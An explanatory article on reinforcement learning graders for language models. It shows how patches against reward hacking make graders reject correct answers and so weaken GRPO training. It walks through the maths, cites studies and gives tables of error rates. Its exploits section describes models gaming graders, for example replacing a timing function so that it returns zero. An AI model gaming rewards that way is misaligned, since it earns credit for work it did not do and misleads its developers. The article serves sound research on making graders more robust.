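# When Exploit Patches Make Graders Too Strict: False Negatives and Lost Learning Signal in Reinforcement Learning

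## Graders, exploit patches and false negatives

Reinforcement learning scores a system's behaviour and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned to predict text, mainly to improve mathematics, programming and tool use. The policy is the model being trained, a rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and the reward is the number that the attempt receives. The grader is the program or model that checks a response and assigns its reward. Many papers call the grader a verifier and the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

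*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the approach popular. On mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a simple rule compared that answer with the known one. On programming-contest problems, the grader just ran the model's program against a fixed set of test cases.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic exercises such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The policy writes out its working and ends with 79.637 in a box. The grader then follows the three steps that Xin (2026) lists for maths graders in *Where the Verifier Fails*: it extracts a piece of text from the response, normalises it (by removing stray spaces, say), and compares it with the reference answer under some rule about what counts as equal. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything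 else earns 0, regardless of the working.

One example of a code task is multiplying square matrices, from KernelBench, a set of problems that involve writing fast programs for graphics processors. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) studied this task in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. The grader compiles the submitted program, checks the shape of its output, compares the numbers with those from a reference solution (the known correct solution that comes with a task), and times the run. The reward is the speed-up over the reference.

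### How GRPO turns rewards into learning

Most of the research on grading errors trains the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second model to estimate how much reward to expect on a task. GRPO does without it and uses the policy's own average on the same task as the yardstick. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, the grader gives each a reward, and the training program computes an advantage for each response:

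advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

It then updates the policy's parameters to make tokens in responses with positive advantage more probable and tokens in responses with negative advantage less probable.

With eight attempts and rewards of 0 or 1, the numbers come out like this:

| Attempts accepted, of 8 | Advantage of each accepted attempt | Advantage of each rejected attempt | Standard deviation |
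|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected | 0 |

When all eight rewards are the same, each equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Whether all the attempts failed or all succeeded, the group has no contrast between success and failure to learn from. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved a more precise result for rewards of 0 or 1. The update on a prompt points from the rejected responses towards the accepted ones, and its strength is scaled exactly by the standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G, where G is the size of the group and k is the number accepted. This value is highest when half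 the responses are accepted, so the model learns the most from an even split.

Bay and Yearick call a group silent when its attempts are all accepted or all rejected. If each attempt has probability p of acceptance, independently of the others, a group of G attempts is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem that the policy solves one time in twenty, about two thirds of groups of eight are silent. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight are silent. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on this kind of training, Verma (2026) describes a run on hard competition mathematics in which roughly 70% of the steps showed a reward of 0 and a loss of exactly 0. The run looked so unproductive that Verma had drafted the order to stop it. The remaining steps, where groups were mixed, had a mean reward of 0.48. Some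 training systems now discard silent groups. The one in *DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with prompts that have both accepted and rejected attempts.

The formula uses only the rewards the grader returns, so a correct answer with a reward of 0 counts exactly as a wrong answer does.

### Exploits, patches and the two kinds of error

An exploit is a way to earn reward without doing the task as intended, and using one is usually called reward hacking. In a simple example from KernelBench, the grader read the time from an ordinary Python function, which a submission could replace with one that always returned zero. The grader then reported an infinite speed-up, however slow the program was. An exploit patch is a change to a grader or its environment meant to stop an exploit from earning reward. For this exploit, Zhong and colleagues suggest checking the integrity of the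 clock or moving the timing into a separate process that the submission cannot modify.

Developers have good reason to write such patches. Zhong and colleagues had three frontier models attack 1,968 terminal tasks for AI agents without seeing the graders' code, and the models found exploits in 323 tasks (16%). Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where the job is to repair a bug in real software and a test suite grades the result. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests on 22.4% of the tasks accepted a repair that behaved differently from the reference solution. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8%.

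A false positive is an incorrect response that the grader accepts. Some false positives are successful exploits, and others are genuine attempts at a program that contain a mistake but pass because the tests are too limited. A false negative is a correct response that the grader rejects. The table shows the four possible outcomes, with invented counts for 1,000 responses.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
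|---|---|---|
| Response is correct (900) | true positive: 810 | false negative: 90 |
| Response is incorrect (100) | false positive: 10 | true negative: 90 |

"Correct" here means meeting the standard the developer intended. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, point out that this standard is a choice. A right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning, but not if the aim is only the right answer.

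The false negative rate is the share of correct responses that the grader rejects, here 90 of 900, or 10%. The wrong share of rejections is the share of rejected responses that were correct, here 90 of 180, or 50%. The two figures differ fivefold because they divide the same 90 responses by different totals. The wrong share of rejections can also be the smaller of the two. If the same grader, with the same error rates, were used on harder tasks where only 100 of 1,000 responses were correct, it would reject 10 correct responses and 810 incorrect ones. The wrong share of rejections would drop to about 1%, while the false negative rate would stay at 10%.

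The literature mixes these two numbers up, so comparing published figures requires checking the denominator. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but had been rejected by a widely used rule-based maths grader. Two language models rechecked them and agreed that 87,000, or 38.5%, were correct. (A manual check of 200 of those found one mistake.) That is a wrong share of rejections, but the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all the model's responses. Xin, citing a different paper, mentions reported false negative rates near 38%, which looks like the same statistic under another name. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that rule-based maths graders accepted 86% of correct responses on average, which is a false negative rate of 14%. The two results are compatible, because a grader that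 rejected 14% of correct responses and accepted no incorrect ones would have a wrong share of rejections of 38.5% if about 82% of all responses were correct.

The false positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that the grader accepts, 10 of 100 in the table. J combines the two error rates:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

In the table, J is 1 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.80. J is also called Youden's index, and Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use it to analyse GRPO in *Rate or Fate?*. It equals the acceptance rate for correct responses minus the acceptance rate for incorrect ones, so it measures how well the grader tells them apart. A perfect grader has a J of 1. At 0, the grader's verdicts carry no information about correctness, and below 0, it accepts incorrect responses more often than correct ones. A grader that rejects everything never rewards an exploit, but its J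 is 0, the same as for a grader that decides by coin toss.

Computing any of these rates requires knowing which responses were correct. People who harden graders often lack that information, so they report two measures that are easier to compute. The attack success rate is the share of deliberate exploit attempts that the grader accepts. The honest pass rate, which papers call the benign pass rate or solve rate, is the share of attempts the grader accepts from a solver that isn't trying to cheat. It doesn't equal one minus the false negative rate, because honest solvers also get things wrong. If the honest pass rate falls after a patch, the grader may have started rejecting correct work or stopped accepting honest mistakes.

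### Random and systematic errors

A single error rate doesn't show which responses the grader gets wrong. Egashira and colleagues call an error random when its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. Researchers simulate random errors by flipping rewards with a fixed probability, which keeps the error rates constant throughout training. The probability of a systematic error also depends on some property of the task or the response. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the grader rejected correct answers that contained the LaTeX code for opening a displayed formula, and in another it rejected correct answers written in English. A policy can learn to avoid a property that triggers rejection or produce one that triggers acceptance, so systematic error rates can change during training.

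Real graders' errors seem to be systematic to a considerable degree. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), also by Xin, measured errors on rollouts from Qwen2.5 models and found a within-group correlation of 0.53, where independent errors would give about 0. The correlation varied with the form of the answer. Gupta and Joshi caution that rollouts in a group also share a prompt, whose difficulty may explain part of the correlation.

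False negatives from an exploit patch will nearly always be systematic. A patch is a rule against some property of the response or of how the policy produced it, so correct work with that property fails every time.

### Three ways to tighten a grader

An exploit patch usually makes the output format stricter, adds a check, or tightens the rule for which answers count as equal.

Verma recommends a strict format, arguing that a grader that searches the text for something like an answer will reward noise that looks like one. Verma's extraction code returns an answer only if the response contains exactly one box, so a correct solution that boxes both an intermediate result and the final one receives no reward.

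In one task, agents had to debug a logistic regression, a standard statistical model. Some attackers faked the signal that the fitting procedure had converged. A patch stopped these fakes by comparing the program's gradients with those of a reference. Zhong and colleagues report that it also rejected honest solutions that had added regularisation, a legitimate change to the quantity being minimised.

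One of the four maths graders in Xin's *Where the Verifier Fails* had an equivalence rule that allowed a small relative error, so it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. Comparing cleaned-up text instead of numerical values would prevent this. A grader Xin tested that works this way rejected every off-by-one answer, but it also rejected 25.4% of the correct answers that differed from the reference only in using a fraction or a decimal.

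Each patch stopped the behaviour it targeted, which is normally all anyone checks. Zhong and colleagues describe the standard response to an exploit as manual and reactive: someone notices it, throws out the submission, patches that one grader and moves on. An exploit is fairly easy to notice because a reader can see that the highly rewarded response is bogus. A false negative is harder to notice because its 0 looks the same as the zeros the policy earned, so finding it requires grading the rejected responses again by some other means. One KernelBench hardening run ended up rejecting every honest solution, yet it was a complete success when judged by attack success rate alone.

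## What wrongly rejected answers do to training

A false negative changes the advantage of every attempt in its group. Suppose four of eight attempts at a problem are correct. With a perfect grader, the correct attempts get an advantage of +1.00 and the incorrect ones get −1.00. If the grader wrongly rejects one correct attempt, the three it accepts get +1.29 and the other five get −0.77. The update then makes the rejected correct answer less likely, and it reduces the likelihood of the four incorrect answers less than it should. A single false negative hardly matters in a run with hundreds of thousands of attempts. The effect of many depends mostly on whether they are random, in which case they largely average out, or concentrated on the same problems and methods.

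### Random errors scale the signal by J

Take a problem that the policy solves with probability s, and a grader whose errors depend only on whether a response is correct. Write FNR for its false negative rate and FPR for its false positive rate. The average reward on the problem is

mean reward = s(1 − FNR) + (1 − s)FPR = FPR + J·s

GRPO subtracts this mean from each reward. On average, that leaves

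- for a correct response: (1 − FNR) − (FPR + J·s) = J(1 − s)
- for an incorrect response: FPR − (FPR + J·s) = −J·s

Suppose a fraction s of the model's responses are correct, and training uses each response's reward minus the average reward, called its advantage. With a perfect grader that gives 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones, the advantages are 1 − s and −s. Random grading errors multiply both expected advantages by J, which is 1 minus the false negative rate minus the false positive rate, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to J. If the grader rejects half of all correct responses and makes no other mistakes, the gap is 0.5.

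GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the gap in advantage is J/σ. From this, Rad and colleagues derived an equation for the share of incorrect responses, p, as training goes on. In its simplest form, with one correct and one incorrect way to answer and a learning rate of η, it reads

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Only J can be negative on the right-hand side, so its sign decides the direction of learning. When J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the policy learns. When J is zero, the policy drifts without any systematic improvement. When J is below zero, p rises towards 1 and training destroys the ability it was meant to build. (If the policy never solves the problem, p is exactly 1 and stays there under any grader.)

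A grader that accepts no incorrect responses can't have a negative J, however strict it is, but most graders accept some. If a grader accepts 10% of incorrect responses, a patch that doesn't change that rate but raises the false negative rate above 90% makes J negative.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, with groups of eight and five runs per setting. They treated the test suite's verdicts as ground truth and corrupted them at fixed rates.

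| J | False negative rate | False positive rate | New problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

When the grader rejected 70% of correct programs, the model still gained 3.2 points, 40% of the 8.0 it gained with clean rewards. Training with only false positives did slightly worse at the same J.

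The paper describes training with J above zero as "rate, not fate": errors slow the policy down, but it ends up in the same place. Its rule of thumb is that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. The paper's own equation suggests that this is too optimistic for the last stretch of training. With a perfect grader, σ shrinks towards zero as the policy approaches perfection, and dividing by a tiny σ magnifies the learning signal from the few remaining failures. With false negatives, σ levels off at √(FNR(1 − FNR)), so the signal stops being magnified further. If the grader rejects half of the correct responses at random, the equation implies that going from 50% to 95% accuracy takes about three times as many steps as with a perfect grader, and going from 50% to 99% takes about five and a half times as many. The experiment stopped after two passes through the data, so it can't settle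 who is right about the end state, and the authors say they remain agnostic.

### One problem, eight attempts

The equation describes average behaviour, but real groups are small and many of them give no learning signal. The next table covers groups of eight responses scored by the same grader, which rejects half of the correct responses at random and accepts no incorrect ones.

| True success rate | Mixed groups, perfect grader | Mixed groups, half of correct responses rejected | Useful signal left |
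|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 8% | 51% |
| 10% | 57% | 34% | 53% |
| 50% | 99% | 90% | 55% |
| 80% | 83% | 98% | 45% |
| 95% | 34% | 99% | 38% |

The middle columns are calculated with the formula for silent groups, using the acceptance rate instead of the success rate. If a policy solves a problem 10% of the time but only 5% of its attempts are accepted, the grader rejects all eight attempts in a group with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%.

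The last column shows the useful part of the update, averaged over all groups, as a percentage of what a perfect grader would provide. Every response this grader accepts is correct, but so are some of the responses it rejects, and moving probability from one correct answer to another doesn't improve accuracy. The useful part of each update is therefore its strength (the standard deviation of the rewards) times the fraction of rejected responses that are actually incorrect.

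On hard problems, training loses signal mainly because far fewer groups are mixed. The mixed groups that remain are nearly as informative as before, since at a 10% success rate only about one rejected response in nineteen is correct. On easy problems, many more of the rejected responses are correct. At an 80% success rate, two thirds of them are, and more than half of the useful signal is lost. The share of mixed groups still rises from 83% to 98%, which someone monitoring the run might mistake for an improvement.

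Lower error rates cause a milder version of the same trouble. When a policy solves a problem every time, a perfect grader produces only silent groups, which don't change the policy. If the grader rejects one of eight correct answers, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the largest penalty possible in a group of eight. The penalty falls on a different answer next time, so the effects cancel out over time, but each one adds noise to an update that should have been zero.

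This may help explain a result from *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), as reported by Gupta and Joshi. Flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. When the researchers flipped the verdicts of whole groups, the best score stayed within 2 points of the clean run even at 15%. A silent group stays silent when all its verdicts are flipped.

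A grader can also reject every form in which the policy writes the correct answer to a problem. Then no attempt at that problem earns a reward, so no group provides a learning signal, however long the run lasts. This may not be visible in the overall error rates. Suppose a grader rejects all correct answers on a tenth of the problems and makes no other mistakes. If the policy does equally well on all the problems, the false negative rate is 10% and J is 0.9. If these errors were random, they would only slow training slightly. Because they are concentrated, the policy never learns from a tenth of the problems, though it learns from the others at full speed.

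### Errors that cluster on particular problems

The effect of a given false negative rate depends on how the errors are spread across problems. Suppose the policy solves each problem 80% of the time and the grader rejects half of all correct answers. If the rejections are random, 98% of groups are mixed. If the grader instead rejects every answer on half of the problems and no correct answers on the other half, only 42% are. The total useful signal is similar (45% and 50% of the clean amount), but with random rejections the policy slowly learns every problem, while with clustered rejections it has no direct way to learn half of them.

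There is some evidence that real errors cluster. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* reports a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group, measured on 24,998 groups of eight attempts by Qwen2.5-1.5B. Xin converts this into an effective sample size, 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7, meaning that the eight verdicts give about as much information about the grader's errors as 1.7 independent verdicts would. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, but 0.47 for fractions, 0.59 for symbolic expressions, 0.66 for intervals and tuples, and 0.69 for square roots. One plausible explanation is that attempts vary in whether they include a unit, whereas if the answer is an interval, nearly every correct attempt has to write one.

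Xin computed the figure from the rule-based graders' verdicts, without the human labels collected for another part of the study. Shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation, and it also affects the count of silent groups. About 65% of groups had identical rewards, compared with the 9 or 10% expected if all problems had the same pass rate, but a mixture of easy and hard problems would raise that share even if the grader made no mistakes. Xin didn't train a policy, so the effect of the clustering on learning has only been calculated.

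Hard problems may produce more false negatives than easy ones. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge each other's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They split the problems into four equal groups by difficulty, measured by how often the 15 models solved them. Gupta and Joshi give the false negative rates as 49.0% in the hardest quarter and 0.6% in the easiest. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so when they got it wrong, they rejected correct answers. Among the hard problems, 39.1% of false negatives contained a mistake in the judge's own solution.

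Zhou and colleagues studied these judges, which had no reference solution, as a way to pick good answers from a finished model, outside training. A grader that has the right answer can't fail in this way. Still, the 49% almost matches the case in the table above where the share of mixed groups at a 10% success rate drops from 57% to 34%. A patch that replaced comparison against a reference with a language model's own judgement would risk this loss on the problems that already have the fewest mixed groups.

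### Filters that mistake rejected problems for hard ones

Developers usually choose training problems by pass rate. They drop as too hard the problems a model never solves, and as too easy the ones it always solves. Some arrange the rest into a curriculum from easy to hard. But the pass rate measures how often the grader accepts the model's answers, which equals the true success rate only if the grader makes no mistakes.

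Xu and colleagues, for example, selected problems for their main experiment partly by requiring that Llama-3.1-8B had solved them more than 5% and at most 20% of the time. If a grader rejects half of the correct answers, a problem that the model solves 8% of the time has a measured pass rate of 4% and falls below the 5% floor. If the grader rejects every correct answer to a problem, its measured pass rate is zero, the same as for an impossible problem. Wrong rejections can also keep problems that are too easy. With half of the correct answers rejected, a problem solved 95% of the time has a measured pass rate of about 48%, so a filter that favors pass rates near 50% would keep it.

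A curriculum does similar damage by moving problems with wrongly rejected answers towards the end, where a short run may never reach them. Filters that work during training, such as the one in *DAPO*, discard a group with identical rewards only after the run has used compute to generate its attempts. If the developer filters out a problem before training, the loss is also harder to discover, because the policy makes no more attempts at it that anyone could recheck.

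Xu and colleagues give a rough idea of how often graders reject correct answers. In their collection of rejected answers to 95,000 problems, the grader had turned down correct work on 40,000 of them. They also tracked these errors during training on 5,000 difficult problems. Early in the run, the grader accepted no attempts on 50% of the problems in a batch. Rechecking by language models reduced this to 35%, which means that 30% of the problems with no accepted attempts had at least one correct attempt. The difference narrowed later in the run, but false negatives still made up about 20% of all attempts on average, and by the end around half of the problems had produced at least one false negative.

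Leaving out problems that are hard to grade also has a drawback. In the same study, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 problems with simple, easily checked answers. It then scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems on which the rule-based grader is known to reject correct answers. When they instead trained it with that faulty grader on 5,000 problems prone to false negatives, it scored 58.6%. Language models graded this test, so the rule-based grader's mistakes didn't affect the scores. The comparison favours the second model somewhat, because half of the test problems came from the same collection as its training data. A version of Qwen specialised in mathematics did better on the AMC, an ordinary contest set, after training on the easily checked problems than after training on the others.

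### Rejecting one method steers the policy to another

When a problem has more than one correct method, a grader that rejects one of them will still produce mixed groups of accepted and rejected attempts. Suppose a policy solves it with method A on 70% of attempts and with method B on 10%, and gets the other 20% wrong. A patch then makes the grader reject A. In a group of eight with one accepted attempt, the accepted attempt, which used B, gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each, whether they used A or were wrong.

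This favours B in the long run. At first, though, rejection in Rad and colleagues' model lowers the probability of common answers most, because they appear most often among the rejected attempts. A therefore loses probability faster than the incorrect answers do. With the numbers above, roughly a quarter to two fifths of the probability A loses in the model's first updates goes to incorrect answers, depending on how varied those are. True accuracy would fall before it recovered, even though the reward rose throughout. No one seems to have tested this, and the model treats methods as unrelated options. In a real network, A and B may share most of their steps, so penalising one could also weaken the other.

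How much the switch from A to B matters depends on B. If the two differ only in notation, the policy changes its notation and loses little. If B works on fewer problems or takes more steps, the policy gives up a better method for a worse one, and its reward doesn't reflect the difference. If the policy never uses B, it has no accepted method to switch to.

### Experiments with injected errors

None of the evidence on training comes from exploit patches. Researchers either injected errors, as Rad and colleagues did, or studied the mistakes an ordinary grader makes.

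Egashira and colleagues ran the most direct test of false negatives, using arithmetic exercises whose answers a program can check exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four attempts at each. At the start, both models earned an average reward of about 0.2. The table shows the share of correct attempts on 500 new problems after training.

| What the grader did | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
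|---|---|---|
| Made no errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejected 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejected 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected correct answers that contained the code for a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejected correct answers that lacked that code | 85.1% | 84.6% |

The paper concludes that false negatives of both types mostly delay training and leave final performance similar. That fits Qwen, which lost at most 1.5 points, but it doesn't fit OLMo very well, since OLMo lost 13.5 points when half of its correct answers were rejected. Even with 16 tries per problem, OLMo solved only 87.0% of the problems, compared with 96.2% after clean training. With only four attempts per problem, false negatives leave many groups with no learning signal. At a success rate of 20%, rejecting half of the correct answers cuts the share of groups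 with both accepted and rejected answers from 59% to 34%.

The systematic errors did less harm than one might expect. When the grader rejected the formula code, the models stopped writing it, and the grader then judged their answers accurately again. They even found ways around a grader that rejected every correct answer in English. For OLMo, having to drop the code did much less harm than having to include it. The harm from a format rule therefore seems to depend on how easily the particular model can follow it, which the false negative rate alone doesn't measure.

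Systematic errors do more damage when the policy can't avoid them by changing how it writes. Egashira and colleagues argue that if a grader rejects every answer from one domain, the policy can at best plateau there. They didn't test this experimentally, but it follows directly from the arithmetic of silent groups.

The most optimistic result about noisy rewards comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv, Xie and colleagues picked a share of the training questions and reversed the reward for every answer to them. With 40% of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B went from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, compared with 75.85% when trained with correct rewards. With 50% reversed, it learned nothing. This matches the theory, because reversing a share f of the rewards gives a J of 1 −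 2f, which is 0.2 at 40% and zero at 50%.

J was −1 on the reversed questions, because the grader rewarded wrong answers and rejected right ones. The model improved anyway, which suggests that what it learned on the other 60% carried over. A policy might therefore learn to solve problems whose correct answers are always rejected, if it can pick up the skill from similar problems. But the experiment mixed false positives with false negatives, and it used PPO, an older algorithm that has no group average.

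The result also does not hold for every model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the questions reversed, although J was still 0.4. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that a model's tolerance of bad rewards depends on how well it can already do the task. Qwen2.5-7B still performed reasonably well in mathematics under misleading rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B did not improve. On difficult logic problems, where both models were weak, neither gained much.

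Some Qwen models may also have seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a relative of the model that Lv and colleagues used, on newly generated calculations that it couldn't have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, while random or incorrect rewards left it about where it started or produced small, unstable gains. The tolerance of 40% errors is therefore a poor basis for deciding how many false negatives to accept from a patch, particularly on tasks the policy hasn't mastered.

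### Repairing a real grader's false negatives

Xu and colleagues used the same rule-based maths grader, 38.5% of whose rejections had proved wrong. They corrected many of its false negatives during training and measured how much the policy improved.

Their correction is a second grader called TinyV, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The rule-based grader checks every response first and rewards those it accepts. TinyV checks only the rejected ones. It takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and outputs "True" to overturn the rejection or "False" to let it stand. The researchers trained TinyV on 159,000 examples, split evenly between wrongly and rightly rejected answers. Some examples were real, and a larger model generated others by rewriting answers in equivalent forms.

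TinyV added just 6% to the time per training step because it checks only rejected answers and outputs one word. A version that reasoned before answering did about as well, but training with it took 54 hours instead of 19.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, the average score over four tests rose from 51.82% to 54.46%.

| Test | Rule-based grader alone | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% |
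| MATH-500 | 72.40% | 73.40% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.65% | 32.40% |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% |

Nearly all of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, and the average of the other three tests rose by only 0.2 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which rose from 57.17% to 59.97% overall, the average of those three tests rose by 1.6 points, mostly because of the AMC. Repairing false negatives helped the policy on the kind of problem where the old grader had been rejecting correct answers, and had little effect elsewhere. A developer who tests a model trained with a strict grader only on standard tests could easily miss the damage.

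The experiment probably overstates the benefit for a typical dataset, since the researchers chose training problems on which the rule-based grader was known to make this mistake. A second grader that can only overturn rejections also can't lower the false positive rate, and as Gupta and Joshi note, the paper doesn't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

### When a delay becomes a permanent loss

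"Delay" suggests that the policy will eventually catch up, but that requires a long enough run, and in practice the budget is fixed. Egashira and colleagues also used a common schedule that lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve, so OLMo had little room left to improve by step 500. When they repeated the experiment with the larger OLMo3-32B, they could run only 250 steps, and the gap between the clean and noisy runs was wider. Someone planning a run can treat random false negatives as a delay only if they are prepared to provide the extra computing time.

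Training for longer doesn't help if the training program also penalises the policy for moving away from its starting model. Many programs include such a penalty, called a KL penalty, to keep training stable. The reward pushes the policy away from the starting model with a force proportional to J/σ, and the penalty pulls it back more strongly the further it has moved. Rad and colleagues show that the policy settles where the two balance, and that this point depends on J. If the penalty is strong, the final gain is roughly proportional to J/σ. In that case, if a policy starts at 50% accuracy and the grader randomly rejects half of its correct answers, the policy achieves about 58% of the gain that a perfect grader would allow.

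This may explain some of the conflicting results in the literature. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments from El Mansouri and colleagues' *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2025) in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty but lacked the usual limit on how far a single update can move the policy. In a short test, restoring that limit recovered about 6 points.

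The remaining permanent losses come from problems on which the policy never receives a reward. The policy may have no acceptable way to write the answer, it may never try the one method that the grader still accepts, or a filter may have removed the problem. More training steps don't help in any of these cases unless the policy learns the missing skill from other problems.

An exploit patch could make the second of these more likely, because developers often install one in the middle of a run. In nearly all the experiments with injected errors, the errors were there from the first step, when the policy still tried a variety of approaches. Training narrows that variety. In Rad and colleagues' model, the most common of several equally acceptable correct methods gradually displaces the others. Suppose that when the patch is installed, the policy uses its main method 99.9% of the time and a correct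 alternative 0.1% of the time. If the patch rejects the main method, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will contain an accepted one. If the same patch had been installed on the first day, when the policy used the alternative 10% of the time, 57% of groups would have contained both accepted and rejected attempts.

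## Tightening answer formats and equivalence rules

When a maths grader rejects an answer, the reason is often just how the answer is written. Suppose a problem asks for the chance of drawing a red ball from a bag of 36 balls, 12 of them red. The reference solution is 1/3, and the policy's response ends with "The answer is 12/36." This is correct unless the problem asked for lowest terms. But the grader has to extract the answer, normalise it and compare it with the reference, and a strict rule at any of these steps can lead to a score of 0.

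### Where 12/36 can fail

An exploit patch may narrow the rule for extracting answers. If the rule requires a boxed answer, the grader has nothing to compare because this response has no box. If the rule takes the last number in the text and recognises only whole numbers and decimals, it extracts 36. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

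Normalisation should then remove whatever doesn't affect the value. For example, a full stop extracted along with the fraction may break a parser that expects only mathematics. Units are harder, because removing them can hide a real mistake. If the reference is 5 cm, a grader that strips units accepts 5 m. A patch that also compares units would prevent this, but it would reject 50 mm unless it can convert, and it might reject a bare 5 when the question specified centimetres.

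In the last step, a text comparison rejects 12/36 because its characters differ from those of 1/3, but a numerical comparison accepts it. Whether a numerical comparison would accept 0.333 depends on the tolerance. That value is 0.1% below 1/3, so a grader that allows an error of 0.01% rejects it. A text comparison also treats {1, 2} and {2, 1} as different, although they are the same set.

### Proving false negatives by rewriting the reference

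In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin counted false negatives without regrading rejected responses, by rewriting reference answers into equivalent forms. If a program rewrites 1/3 as 12/36, the result is known to be correct, so any grader that rejects it has produced a false negative. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. Xin collected 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic because real datasets contain few sets and intervals, and applied 43 kinds of rewrite, including some that changed the meaning to test for false positives. Running four grader configurations on the results gave 307,420 verdicts.

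Two of the graders are configurations of Math-Verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face. The default looks for LaTeX, and the other looks only for plain expressions. The third grader is the text normaliser from DeepSeekMath, and the fourth is a cascade that tries an exact text match, then a numeric comparison, then symbolic algebra.

The plain-expression configuration accepted 53.8% of the meaning-preserving rewrites, the LaTeX one 79.9%, the cascade 87.3% and the text normaliser 95.2%. The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs, so changing one setting can reverse about half the verdicts on a test like this without changing what counts as a correct answer.

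The ranking is less reliable than it looks, because Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle. The text normaliser is not meant to handle sets or unreduced fractions, and it rejected every one of them. Recalculating from Xin's counts, on the same 31,266 pairs for all four configurations, gives scores from about 42% to 87% and puts the text normaliser level with the cascade. This measure is closer to what matters in training, where a correct answer in an unsupported form still gets a 0.

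The next table shows the share of correct answers that three of the configurations accepted, by form.

| Form of the correct answer | Math-Verify, LaTeX | Math-Verify, plain | Text normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces or punctuation | 62.8% | 50.0% | 95.6% |
| Unreduced fraction, such as 12/36 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Set | 62.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Square root | 99.8% | 68.6% | 64.9% |
| Inside a box | 75.1% | 8.0% | 0% |
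| Followed by a unit | 100% | 50.0% | 100% |
| With a percent sign (20 cases) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| After "The answer is" | 39.6% | 28.2% | 48.9% |

None of these graders is the strictest on every form. The LaTeX configuration accepted every unreduced fraction but rejected more than a third of the answers with extra spaces or punctuation, in some cases because of a single full stop. The text normaliser accepted 0% of boxed answers because it is designed to run after another program has taken the answer out of its box. That isn't a defect in itself, but a developer who used the normaliser without that program would reject every boxed answer.

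The cascade is missing from the table because its parser crashed on sets, unreduced fractions and boxed answers, so it returned no verdict on them. It accepted every meaning-preserving rewrite it could parse, so relaxing its comparison rule would not help.

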